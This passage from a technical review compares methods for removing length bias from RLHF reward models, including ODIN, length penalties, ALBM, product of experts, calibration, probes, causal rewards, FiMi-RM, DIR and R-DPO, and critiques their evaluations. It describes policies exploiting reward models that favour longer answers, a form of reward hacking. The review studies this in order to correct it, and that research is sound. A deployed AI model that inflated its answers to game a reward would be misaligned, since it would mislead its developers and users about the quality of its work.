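|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Accuracy, preferred answer longer | 86.8 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Accuracy, rejected answer longer | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

The correlation loss accounted for nearly all of the reduction in correlation with length and didn't lower accuracy. Adding the orthogonality loss changed the correlation very little and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but *ODIN* reports that it led to better policies. Two rank correlations, which the correlation loss doesn't target, also fell from 0.42 and 0.34 to below 0.01.

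The quality head still favors longer answers when it compares two answers to the same prompt. Human raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together with the accuracies in the table, this means that the quality head picks the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

A likely reason is that the correlation covers answers to many different prompts. A head could score the longer of two answers higher on every prompt and still show no overall correlation if it also gave lower scores to all answers on prompts that call for long ones. The correlation loss doesn't isolate the within-prompt differences that the policy can exploit. *RRM* (2024), which proposes a broader fix, makes the related point that ODIN enforces a necessary but not sufficient condition for the quality score to be independent of length.

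### The frontiers

The researchers then trained policies from Vicuna-7B on 7,494 prompts, using PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while ReMax compares each answer's reward with that of the policy's most likely answer.

GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna-7B's on 300 open-ended prompts from the test set of LIMA, a small instruction dataset. It rated each pair twice, with the order swapped. The results are win scores, which equal 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Differences in win score are twice as large as differences in win rate if ties count as half, so a win score of 70 corresponds to a win rate of 60%.

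To draw quality–length frontiers, the researchers searched a grid of 324 PPO configurations, varying the learning rate, the KL weight, two clipping thresholds and the number of answers collected per round. They did not finish all the runs at the lowest KL weight. ReMax has only two of these settings, so they added KL weights to cover more lengths. They judged up to three checkpoints from each run: step 500, the last step (702) and the one with the highest reward.

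With both algorithms, ODIN's frontier was higher than the ordinary reward model's at every length from 210 tokens up. This lead is more convincing because the ordinary reward model had the advantage of more compute and of extra runs with a length penalty or a cap on the reward.

The lead is less consistent below 210 tokens. The researchers suggest that answers this short may be worse because the starting model, Vicuna-7B, averages 220 tokens. But a developer who wants answers shorter than the starting model's would care most about that range.

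### The head-to-head with a length penalty

A separate comparison isolates the length penalty. The researchers applied it to the ordinary reward with these values of $\alpha$:

- **ReMax:** 0.000001, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001
- **PPO:** 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001

The length penalty raised the frontier with both ReMax and PPO, but ODIN raised it further. The lengths ranged from about 210 to 260 tokens with ReMax and from about 185 to 220 with PPO.

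The main text of *ODIN* says that the researchers ran fewer experiments with the penalty because of limited compute, while the appendix says that the penalty tends to have more data points. These statements can both be true. The researchers apparently tried the penalty on only some combinations of the other settings, so it had fewer runs in total. For this comparison, they kept only the ODIN and ordinary runs with those same combinations. Each combination had one ODIN run but several penalty runs, one for each $\alpha$.

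The penalty therefore had more chances to produce a high score, and ODIN still did better. But the full search over the other settings was never run with the penalty, so the comparison may not include the penalty's best combination.

The range of $\alpha$ is a bigger concern. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that had learned only that the longer answer wins 66% of the time would score the longer answer $\ln(0.66/0.34)\approx0.66$ higher. Even the strongest penalty, 0.001 per token, offsets this only if the two answers differ by about 660 tokens, three times the length of an average Vicuna-7B answer. The three weakest ReMax penalties had almost no effect. At 0.00001 per token, 100 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.001, which moves a predicted preference from 50% to 49.98%.

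The best $\alpha$ may therefore have been above the range tested. This is a rough estimate, because the slope of reward against length may be much smaller on the policy's own answers, and part of the higher reward for longer answers reflects better quality. But *ODIN* reports neither that slope nor the best-performing $\alpha$, and its search stopped at 0.001, so its results can't show whether 0.003 would have done better.

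The researchers also compared the two methods' best checkpoints at roughly equal average lengths (230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax, and 230 and 240 for PPO). GPT-4 and eight college students judged the answers. The ODIN policies won all five comparisons, and their lead was largest at 260 tokens.

Several details limit how much weight these comparisons can bear:

- The human raters saw only 60 prompts per comparison, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 6 points.
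- The reported numbers of ratings don't quite fit together. Eight raters with 90 judgments each make 720, enough to rate 240 pairs of answers three times, but five comparisons of 60 prompts have 300 pairs.
- The researchers chose the checkpoints by their GPT-4 scores on the same 300 prompts, which flatters both methods.

Still, the results were consistent across two algorithms and two kinds of judge, and matching the lengths removes the most obvious source of error. The guidelines also asked the human raters to consider brevity, which gave them less reason to reward padding.

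All five comparisons used answers longer than Vicuna-7B's average of 220 tokens. The results support ODIN for policies whose answers have grown a little, but they don't show how it would compare with a penalty strong enough to make answers shorter than they were at the start. They also show that removing the length head doesn't by itself keep answers from growing.

In one example, an ODIN policy asked to prove that 3+5=9 replied in 18 tokens that the statement was incorrect and the sum was 8. A policy trained with the length penalty made the same correction in 69 tokens, adding a reminder that this was basic math and an offer of further help. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

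On four standard benchmarks, ODIN policies did about as well as policies trained on the ordinary reward whose responses were the same length. The largest consistent difference was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where ODIN policies scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher.

*ODIN* attributes its advantage to the fact that a constant penalty can remove only a linear relation between reward and length, while ODIN's rank correlations also disappeared. But the researchers didn't measure rank correlations after applying the penalty. Another possible explanation is that the length head changes what the rest of the network learns. If the length head already accounts for the easy pairs, training can use the network's features to explain the hard ones. A penalty added after training can't have that effect. If this explanation is right, ODIN should also be more accurate on preference pairs than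 an ordinary reward model with a penalty.

### Later reruns

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* made that comparison while testing its own method. It trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues, using two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. It then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO training. The win rates below are length-controlled, with GPT-4 as judge and the starting model as baseline. Average lengths in tokens are in parentheses.

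| | Ordinary reward | Length penalty | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.5% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy, rejected answer longer | 56.9% | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Win rate, best of eight | 68.3% (148) | 69.2% (144) | 71.4% (115) |
| Win rate, DPO | 58.6% (254) | 57.7% (227) | 58.9% (244) |
| **Gemma2-9B** | | | |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 66.4% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
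| Accuracy, rejected answer longer | 47.6% | 51.8% | 56.7% |
| Win rate, best of eight | 62.9% (179) | 62.7% (158) | 63.5% (168) |
| Win rate, DPO | 57.4% (267) | 57.8% (250) | 58.0% (214) |

Across all pairs, ODIN was 0.4 points less accurate than the penalized reward with Qwen and 0.5 points more accurate with Gemma. This gives little support to the idea that a separate length head helps the network learn more about quality. ODIN did better on pairs with a longer rejected answer, especially with Gemma, but a stronger penalty would also have raised accuracy on those pairs.

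ODIN's win rate was higher than the penalty's in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. With 805 instructions, each rate has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so none of these differences is conclusive by itself. Two other tests of the DPO policies gave mixed results. On MT-Bench, where a model scores conversations from 1 to 10, ODIN scored higher with Qwen (4.53 against 4.23) and about the same with Gemma (3.81 against 3.84). On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, ODIN scored 2 points higher with Qwen and 0.4 points lower with Gemma.

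The penalty in these experiments also seems weak. Its coefficient isn't reported, and with Qwen it shortened the best-of-eight answers by only 4 tokens, compared with 33 for ODIN. Best-of-eight selection needs no policy training, so the researchers could have tried dozens of penalties by reranking the same answers, then compared ODIN with the penalty that matched its length of 115 tokens.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 rerun on a smaller model, OpenLLaMA-3B, in which the ODIN policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.19%, compared with 18.97% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward. But the ODIN policy also scored below the model it started from, which had a win rate of 16.97%, so the training run itself may have failed.

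### Keeping the length head and weighting it by prompt

Discarding the length head treats every prompt alike. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this is a mistake because some prompts call for longer answers. For example, they expect people to want detail when asking for an explanation "like I'm five", but a direct answer is enough when someone asks what makes garlic spicy.

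Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps the length head and adds a third head that sees only the prompt. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=r^Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

where the third head sets the weight $w(x)$. A weight near zero makes the reward ignore the length score on that prompt, and a large positive weight makes longer answers score higher. The main ranking loss uses this combined reward. ALBM also uses ODIN's correlation and orthogonality losses, plus a ranking loss on each of the first two heads separately, so that each has to predict the human choices without the other.

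The length head remains part of the reward during reinforcement learning. When $w(x)$ is positive, the policy can still earn more reward by writing more, so ALBM depends on the third head correctly identifying which prompts need long answers.

Bu and colleagues tested ALBM mainly on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, ODIN, and the length-balanced data that Singhal and colleagues had tried. They then used GPT-4o to compare each PPO-trained policy with the one trained on the ordinary reward.

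| | Ordinary reward | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred answer longer | 80.6% | 55.7% | 54.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy, rejected answer longer | 35.8% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 53.5% |
| Average tokens after PPO | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Wins / ties / losses (%) | – | 25 / 30 / 45 | 28 / 41 / 31 | 37 / 35 / 28 |

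The starting model averaged 198 tokens. ODIN removed nearly all of the growth in length, and ALBM removed about half.

ODIN lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on WebGPT, compared with 0.9 points on OpenAssistant. WebGPT may be a harder case. Singhal and colleagues found that nearly all of the reward PPO gained on this dataset came from length, which suggests that an ordinary reward model learns little else from it. If so, removing length leaves a weak quality score.

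Bu and colleagues call pairs with a longer preferred answer "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral", and they interpret ODIN's extra errors on the length-sensitive pairs as a sign of overcorrection. But the labels depend only on whether the preferred answer is longer, not on what the prompt asked for. A longer answer may have been preferred because it was correct, and a shorter one may have been preferred on a prompt that called for detail. Any method that reduces a preference for long answers will tend to make more errors on length-sensitive pairs and fewer on length-neutral ones.

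A better test of ALBM's main idea used four categories of Reddit questions (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice). Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much this changed the reward model's accuracy. Across the categories, ALBM's sensitivity to length followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did. This suggests that the third head learned something about which questions benefit from longer answers, though the test covered only four categories.

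ALBM was more accurate than ODIN in all five settings that Bu and colleagues tested, which included two other datasets and two other base models. It was more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only two of them, by 1.0 and 1.7 points, and less accurate in the other three, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. The extra heads lengthen a forward pass by 0.75%.

The policy results are uncertain because the test set was probably small. Bu and colleagues report the percentages of wins, ties and losses separately for the two groups of prompts, and all the percentages are even, which suggests 50 prompts per group, or 100 in total. With 100 prompts, ALBM's 9-point lead in wins over losses would have a standard error of about 8 points, and ODIN's 3-point deficit would have a similar one. Neither policy would then be clearly better or worse than the one trained on the ordinary reward.

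Bu and colleagues also didn't match the policies by length. They compared every policy at the same training step and did not adjust GPT-4o's verdicts for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that this protocol differs from ODIN's own, so the rerun doesn't directly contradict the original result. ODIN nearly tied its opponent with answers that were 21% shorter, which a judge with a length bias would tend to mark down. Part of ALBM's better score may likewise come from its answers being 22 tokens longer than ODIN's.

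Bu and colleagues did not test a length penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether ALBM improves on one. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) later used both ALBM and a length penalty as baselines for PPO, but fixed the penalty at the commonly copied value of 0.001.

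## Other ways to remove length from a reward model

ODIN collects the effect of length in a second head and then drops that head. Other methods remove the effect of length with a second model, a correction to a trained reward model's scores, or an extra training loss. Researchers compared four of the six methods below with a length penalty, but only one comparison clearly included several values of $\alpha$.

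### A second model that absorbs length

A product of experts multiplies the predictions of two models, so that each one only has to supply what the other lacks. Shen and colleagues train a large reward model, the main expert, alongside a small one, the bias-only expert. With scores $r_\phi$ and $r_\psi$, the combined reward is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\mathrm{Softmax}\big(\log r_\phi(x,y)+\log r_\psi(x,y)\big)$$

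which is proportional to the product of the two. The effect is easiest to see if each expert gives a Bradley–Terry probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. Let $\Delta_\phi$ and $\Delta_\psi$ be the differences between the two answers' scores under each expert. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\,\sigma(\Delta_\psi)}{\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\,\sigma(\Delta_\psi)+\sigma(-\Delta_\phi)\,\sigma(-\Delta_\psi)}=\sigma(\Delta_\phi+\Delta_\psi)$$

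On this reading, a product of experts adds two scores, just as ODIN's ranking loss does. ODIN uses a correlation loss to decide which score accounts for length. Shen and colleagues instead try to make the second model too crude to learn much else:

1. The bias-only expert has 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main expert.
2. It trains at a higher learning rate, which favors simple patterns. The researchers recommend about three times the main expert's rate, though their experiments used 1.6 times.
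3. They add random noise to its input tokens, which blurs the words but leaves their number unchanged.
4. Both experts train together on the ranking loss. Only the main expert supplies rewards during PPO.

Nothing in this procedure measures length, so the bias-only expert could also learn other simple cues, including useful ones. Its accuracy is a rough check on how much else it learned. With 560 million parameters, it predicted 56.4% of human choices in Anthropic's dialogues. Always picking the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time in a test set from the same collection, so this expert may have learned little beyond length. With 7.1 billion parameters, the bias-only expert reached 66.7%, nearly the same as the main expert's 67.5%. Despite the noise, an expert that accurate has clearly learned more than length, and discarding what it learned would discard some of what people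 value.

Shen and colleagues trained policies from three starting models. The average answer lengths below are probably in characters, because some are above 512, the token limit for answers.

| Starting model | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward | PPO, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

On a second set of prompts, the length of the Alpaca policy's responses rose from 532 to 721 with the ordinary reward and to 617 with the product of experts. Across all six comparisons, the product of experts removed between 51% and 70% of the growth in length.

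Human raters and GPT-4 also preferred the shorter answers. Counting ties as half a win, the Alpaca policy had a win rate against ordinary PPO of 57.5% in human comparisons and 59.6% in GPT-4's. A bias toward length would have favored ordinary PPO's longer answers, so it can't explain this result. The policy's win rates against its starting model were lower, at 54.2% and 56.4%, which suggests that ordinary PPO had made the answers slightly worse. The human evaluation covered only a limited number of samples.

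Shen and colleagues did not test a length penalty or calculate a length-controlled win rate. On a summarization task, they found that an ordinary KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$ reduced the average summary length from 220 to 51, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time. Their main results show that the product of experts improves on an uncorrected reward, but a simple control might have improved on it too.

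### Correcting a finished reward model

Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration needs only a reward model's scores. It treats each score as true quality plus a bias that depends on length:

$$r(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(|y|)$$

If true quality has no relation to length, the average score at each length reveals the bias, up to a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. The method estimates it by local regression:

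1. Score a large sample of answers.
2. For an answer of length $\ell$, take the scored answers closest to it in length and fit a straight line to their rewards, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
3. Read off the line's value at $\ell$ as the estimated bias $\hat b(\ell)$.
4. Subtract $\hat b(\ell)$ from the answer's reward.

Huang and colleagues refit the line for every length, so the estimates together trace a curve. A length penalty corresponds to using the same line everywhere. They report an average accuracy gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models, and higher length-controlled win rates for policies trained on the corrected rewards.

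Like the regression slope used to set a length penalty, this correction treats any real advantage of longer answers as bias. It also pools answers to different prompts.

*One Bias After Another* corrects the reward model's internal features instead. Its method, a linear probe, looks for a direction in the feature vector $f(x,y)$ that separates long answers from short ones. *One Bias After Another* builds this direction from answers to the same questions, so the prompt can't account for the difference:

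$$p=\mathrm{normalize}\big(\bar f_{\text{long}}-\bar f_{\text{short}}\big)$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{long}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{short}}$ are the average features of the long and short answers. The correction removes the part of each answer's features that lies along $p$:

$$f_{\text{null}}=f-(p^\top f)\,p$$

The reward model then scores the answer from $f_{\text{null}}$. If the head is linear, with weights $W$, the new reward is

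$$r_{\text{null}}=r-(Wp)(p^\top f)$$

This is similar to a length penalty, with the network's own verbosity signal, $p^\top f$, in place of the number of tokens and $Wp$ in place of $\alpha$. The reward model's weights therefore determine the strength of the correction, which doesn't have to be tuned. The correction can also be nonlinear in the number of tokens if the verbosity signal is.

The researchers built the first probe from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each problem they had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

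All five reward models tested failed this check, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa scored the padded answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A positive length penalty would make these newer models worse. The probe narrowed the gap in both cases because it removes the verbosity signal whether that signal raises or lowers the score.

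The probe's effect on other data was mixed but mostly in the intended direction. On RewardBench 2, a broader set of test prompts, it cut the DeBERTa model's rank correlation with length from 0.611 to 0.067. For a newer Llama-based model, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, which the researchers interpret as undoing an overcorrection. Average accuracy over the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

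The test most relevant to policies used best-of-64 selection. The researchers fitted new probes on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on 512 others. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models, and the probe did better than Huang and colleagues' calibration on both measures. On new GSM8K problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

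According to *One Bias After Another*, the probe did better than the calibration because the calibration pools prompts. The probe's small gain in accuracy suggests that length bias did little harm to these newer reward models on mathematics. The main comparison was with calibration, so it does not show how well a penalty would have done with the best $\alpha$, positive or negative, for each reward model.

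### Training losses that discourage length information

Three other methods change reward model training. Each keeps the usual ranking loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ and adds a term that grows when the reward model's output or features contain information about length, but the methods detect this information differently.

**Causal rewards.** In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for a reward that would not change if the same answer were written at a different length, a property they call counterfactual invariance. Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in length, which are hard to make. They therefore enforce a weaker condition that counterfactual invariance implies, which is that the reward should be statistically independent of length.

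To measure dependence, they sort the answers in the training data into $M$ bins by length and compare the distributions of rewards in every pair of bins. The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{P}[g]-\mathbb E_{Q}[g]\big)^2$$

This is the largest squared difference between the two distributions' averages that any function $g$ in a chosen family can find. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The full loss is

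$$\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'})$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. Unlike a correlation, this term can detect a curved relation, or a difference in spread between short and long answers.

Making the reward fully independent of length, like forcing their correlation to zero, overcorrects if longer answers are better on some prompts. A second version applies the term to preferred and rejected answers separately. Preferred answers can then score higher overall, even if more of them are long, but the term still discourages a link between reward and length within each group.

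**FiMi-RM.** *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* introduces a method that learns the shape of the length bias before removing it. Training has three stages:

1. The reward model trains for 480 steps on $\mathcal{L}_R$ alone and picks up a length bias.
2. A network $g$ with about 6,400 parameters, which sees only an answer's length, trains for 240 steps to predict the reward. Its loss is $-|\rho(r,g(|y|))|$, with the reward model held fixed.
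3. For the last 218 steps, training alternates every eight steps between the two. The reward model minimizes $\mathcal{L}_R+|\rho(r,g(|y|))|$ with $g$ held fixed, and $g$ then looks for any length bias that remains.

The loss uses an ordinary Pearson correlation, but $g$ can be a nonlinear function of length. The function of length that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length. If that function has no correlation with the reward, answers of every length get the same average reward. The alternation matters because removing the reward's correlation with one function of length may leave a correlation with another.

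With the small network added, a training run took about 32 minutes instead of 43, because the total number of steps is unchanged and many of them update only $g$.

**Information-theoretic debiasing.** The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, called DIR, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. Let $c$ be the reward model's predicted choice between two answers and let $b$ record whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The aim is to maximize

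$$I(c;\,x,y_w,y_l)-\lambda\, I(c;\,b)$$

so that the prediction depends on the answers' content but reveals nothing about their relative length. Neither quantity can be computed exactly. Minimizing the usual ranking loss raises a lower bound on the first. For the second, DIR lowers an upper bound with the help of a classifier:

1. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's to get $\Delta f$.
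2. Train a small classifier $q_\psi$ to predict $b$ from $\Delta f$.
3. Update the reward model so that the classifier does no better on the true labels than on labels borrowed from other pairs in the batch.

For a batch of $B$ pairs, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q_\psi(b_i\mid\Delta f_i)-\frac1B\sum_j\log q_\psi(b_j\mid\Delta f_i)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is large when a pair's features predict its own label, and the second is large when those features predict the other pairs' labels equally well. Their difference is therefore positive on average only if the features carry information about which answer is longer.

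DIR compares two answers to the same prompt, while FiMi-RM and causal rewards pool answers to different prompts and so share ODIN's weakness. But DIR's label is coarse, since it is the same for a length difference of 5 tokens as for one of 500.

DIR reduced the measured length bias only modestly. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between reward and length was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for DIR. In the training data, preferred answers were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707, including the prompt). A reward model can evidently learn to correlate reward with length even from such data, although part of the correlation may reflect real quality.

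Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy pairs, where surface cues tend to favor the right answer. The overall score rose by less than a point. One would expect these changes if the reward model simply relied less on surface cues.

### Does a curved bias need a curved correction?

FiMi-RM is based on the argument that length bias is nonlinear, so a constant penalty per token can't correct it accurately. The fitted curves support the claim that the bias is nonlinear. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in places sloped slightly down.

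Suppose a reward model's length bias adds 0.01 to the reward per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and a developer subtracts a length penalty of 0.005 per token. Going from 50 to 100 tokens still raises the reward by 0.25, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by 0.5. Among equally good answers, the penalized reward is highest at 100 tokens.

A constant penalty does most harm when the answers to one prompt fall on both sides of the bend. If a policy's answers to a prompt all have between 150 and 250 tokens, they all lie on the flat part, and a single slope (close to zero in this example) is enough. The curve is also fitted to many prompts together, so part of its shape may come from the kinds of questions that get long answers.

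*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports an experiment that replaced the small network with other functions, which lets us estimate the size of the effect. All versions used Qwen2.5-7B to pick the best of eight answers.

| Function fitted to length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiMi-RM's network | 72.59% | 76.39% | 543 |
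| Straight line | 71.67% | 75.30% | 501 |
| Simpler neural network | 71.35% | 75.26% | 550 |
| Convolutional network | 71.15% | 74.29% | 516 |
| Polynomial | 67.11% | 71.54% | 722 |
| No correction | 69.25% | 73.84% | 638 |

The curve beat the straight line by only 0.92 points, which is less than the standard error of a single win rate (up to 1.7 points). Two other flexible networks did slightly worse than the line, and the polynomial did worse than no correction. If curvature were the main problem, the flexible functions should have beaten the line more consistently.

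The straight line achieves most of FiMi-RM's improvement: 72% if the uncorrected score is 69.25%, as reported in this experiment, or 79% if it is 68.25%, as reported in the main results. The discrepancy may be a misprint.

When $g$ is a straight line, the correlation with $g(|y|)$ is the same size as the correlation with length itself. This version of FiMi-RM therefore uses the same kind of linear measure as ODIN, and its 71.67% is close to ODIN's 71.38%. Both are more than 2 points above the length penalty's 69.22%. All three corrections are linear, so curvature can't explain this gap. Either removing length during training works better than subtracting it afterwards, or the penalty was too weak.

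### How the methods compare with a length penalty

The four comparisons with a penalty differed in how they chose its strength and whether they took answer length into account:

| Method | Length penalty used | Comparison at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Local regression | 0.001 per character for all reward models | No |
| Causal rewards | Seven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.001 | Quality–length frontier |
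| FiMi-RM | A fixed coefficient, value not reported | No |
| DIR | 0.001, apparently per token | No |

FiMi-RM has the most complete results. The next table gives the length-controlled win rate against the starting model, the raw win rate, and the average length in tokens.

| | Length penalty | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of eight | 69.22% / 74.54% / 144 | 72.59% / 76.39% / 125 |
| Gemma2-9B, best of eight | 62.69% / 65.62% / 158 | 66.68% / 67.77% / 123 |
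| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 57.67% / 62.89% / 227 | 62.17% / 67.32% / 174 |
| Gemma2-9B, DPO | 57.78% / 60.03% / 250 | 59.47% / 61.61% / 189 |

FiMi-RM's length-controlled win rate was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than the length penalty's, and 1.2 to 3.3 points higher than ODIN's across all four settings. Its DPO policies also scored higher than the penalty's on MT-Bench (4.82 against 4.23 with Qwen, 3.99 against 3.84 with Gemma) and on IFEval, which tests how often a model follows explicit instructions (by 2.4 points with Qwen and 1.4 with Gemma).

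But FiMi-RM's answers were also 13% to 24% shorter than those produced with the length penalty. The penalty is the same one used in the comparison with ODIN and appears to be weak, so FiMi-RM's lead may not hold at equal length.

Further tests compared FiMi-RM only with the ordinary reward. After training on a more varied set of preferences, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate for best-of-eight selection from 62.0% to 66.6%, and the raw rate from 68.7% to 71.7%. The average length barely changed, from 1,627 to 1,595 characters, so this is good evidence that the method can improve which answer gets chosen as well as shorten answers. The gain was smaller under SimPO, a preference loss that averages likelihood over tokens, where the win rate rose from 53.7% to 55.0% and length fell from 711 to 549 characters. It was larger under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares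 several answers to each prompt, where the win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% and length fell from 1,285 to 999 characters.

The researchers tested DIR by training policies with PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measuring their average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They also compared most of the policies with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. A dash means they didn't report that test for the penalty.

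| Reward used for PPO | Average accuracy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.31% | 29.38% | 13.21% |
| Length penalty | 61.36% | – | – |
| Product of experts | 63.14% | 26.58% | 11.41% |
| ALBM | 63.92% | 26.83% | 10.61% |
| DIR | 66.20% | 31.30% | 19.66% |

DIR beat the ordinary reward by 6.5 points in length-controlled win rate, which is a large lead. With a weaker starting model, the lead was 1.5 points (5.46% against 3.93%), and DIR's raw win rate was slightly lower. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, DIR's answers from the Llama-3.1 starting model averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM. The product of experts had a lower length-controlled win rate than the ordinary reward with both starting models, so its original advantage didn't carry over here.

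The penalty's accuracy results look more like the product of a bad training run than the usual effect of shorter answers. With the stronger starting model, which averaged 62.83%, PPO with the penalty lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 83.9% to 76.0% and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 72.3% to 65.1%. But accuracy on Race, a reading test, rose from 66.5% to 78.9%. With the weaker starting model, the same penalty raised average accuracy from 55.7% to 56.5%. Repeating the run with the same $\alpha$, or trying other values, would have shown whether the penalty was responsible.

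*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* also added DIR's extra term to DPO and compared it with Park and colleagues' version of DPO, which has a length term. Win rates on Arena-Hard were measured against the starting model. With the weaker starting model, DIR had a win rate of 45.3% with 405 tokens, and the length term had 41.0% with 407. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIR had 49.1% with 685 tokens, and the length term had 46.6% with 691. These results favor DIR at similar lengths, but the paper doesn't report the strength of the length term. All the win rates are below 50%, so none of these DPO runs improved on its starting model.

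Wang and colleagues tested the penalty more fairly by training 56 policies with an ordinary reward, using every combination of seven values of $\alpha$, four KL weights and two learning rates. They trained another 60 with the version of their causal reward that treats preferred and rejected answers separately, using every combination of three numbers of bins, five values of $\lambda$ and four KL weights. All started from a Llama-3 8B model fine-tuned on the preferred answers in the Alpaca dataset. The causal rewards gave the higher quality–length frontier, and both versions were also ahead on a smoothed curve of score against length.

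The penalty was tested in 56 runs, but four of its seven values were 0.00001 or less, so only 24 runs had a penalty likely to matter. The smoothed curve averages over all 56, which puts the penalty at a disadvantage. The frontier is less affected because it keeps only the best runs. However, the largest $\alpha$ was 0.001, the same upper limit as in *ODIN*, and a stronger penalty might have done better.

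The causal runs also used 15 separately trained reward models, while the penalized runs all shared one. Keeping the best policies from 15 reward models can raise the frontier even if the causal method adds nothing. Training several ordinary reward models would have separated the effect of this selection from the effect of the method. Wang and colleagues show the frontier only as a plot, without numerical lengths or win rates, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

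There is fairly good evidence that these methods improve on an uncorrected reward, especially for FiMi-RM and DIR. The evidence that they improve on a well-tuned penalty comes mainly from the causal frontier, which has the limitations above. For FiMi-RM and DIR, no one has yet searched a range of $\alpha$ that includes penalties strong enough to match their answer lengths, so a poorly chosen $\alpha$ could account for part or all of their lead over the penalty.

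## Preference losses with a length correction

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so any length correction has to go into the preference loss. R-DPO adds a length penalty to the loss, so it also works as a simple control for SamPO and LD-DPO, which change how much the tokens of the longer answer count. The other control is SimPO, whose loss averages log probability over tokens.

### From the length penalty to R-DPO

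Park and colleagues derived R-DPO by repeating the DPO derivation with the penalized reward $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$. Solving the formula for the best policy for $r$ now gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

As in DPO, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, but the length terms remain because the answers differ in length. If $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the policy's implicit reward, the loss is

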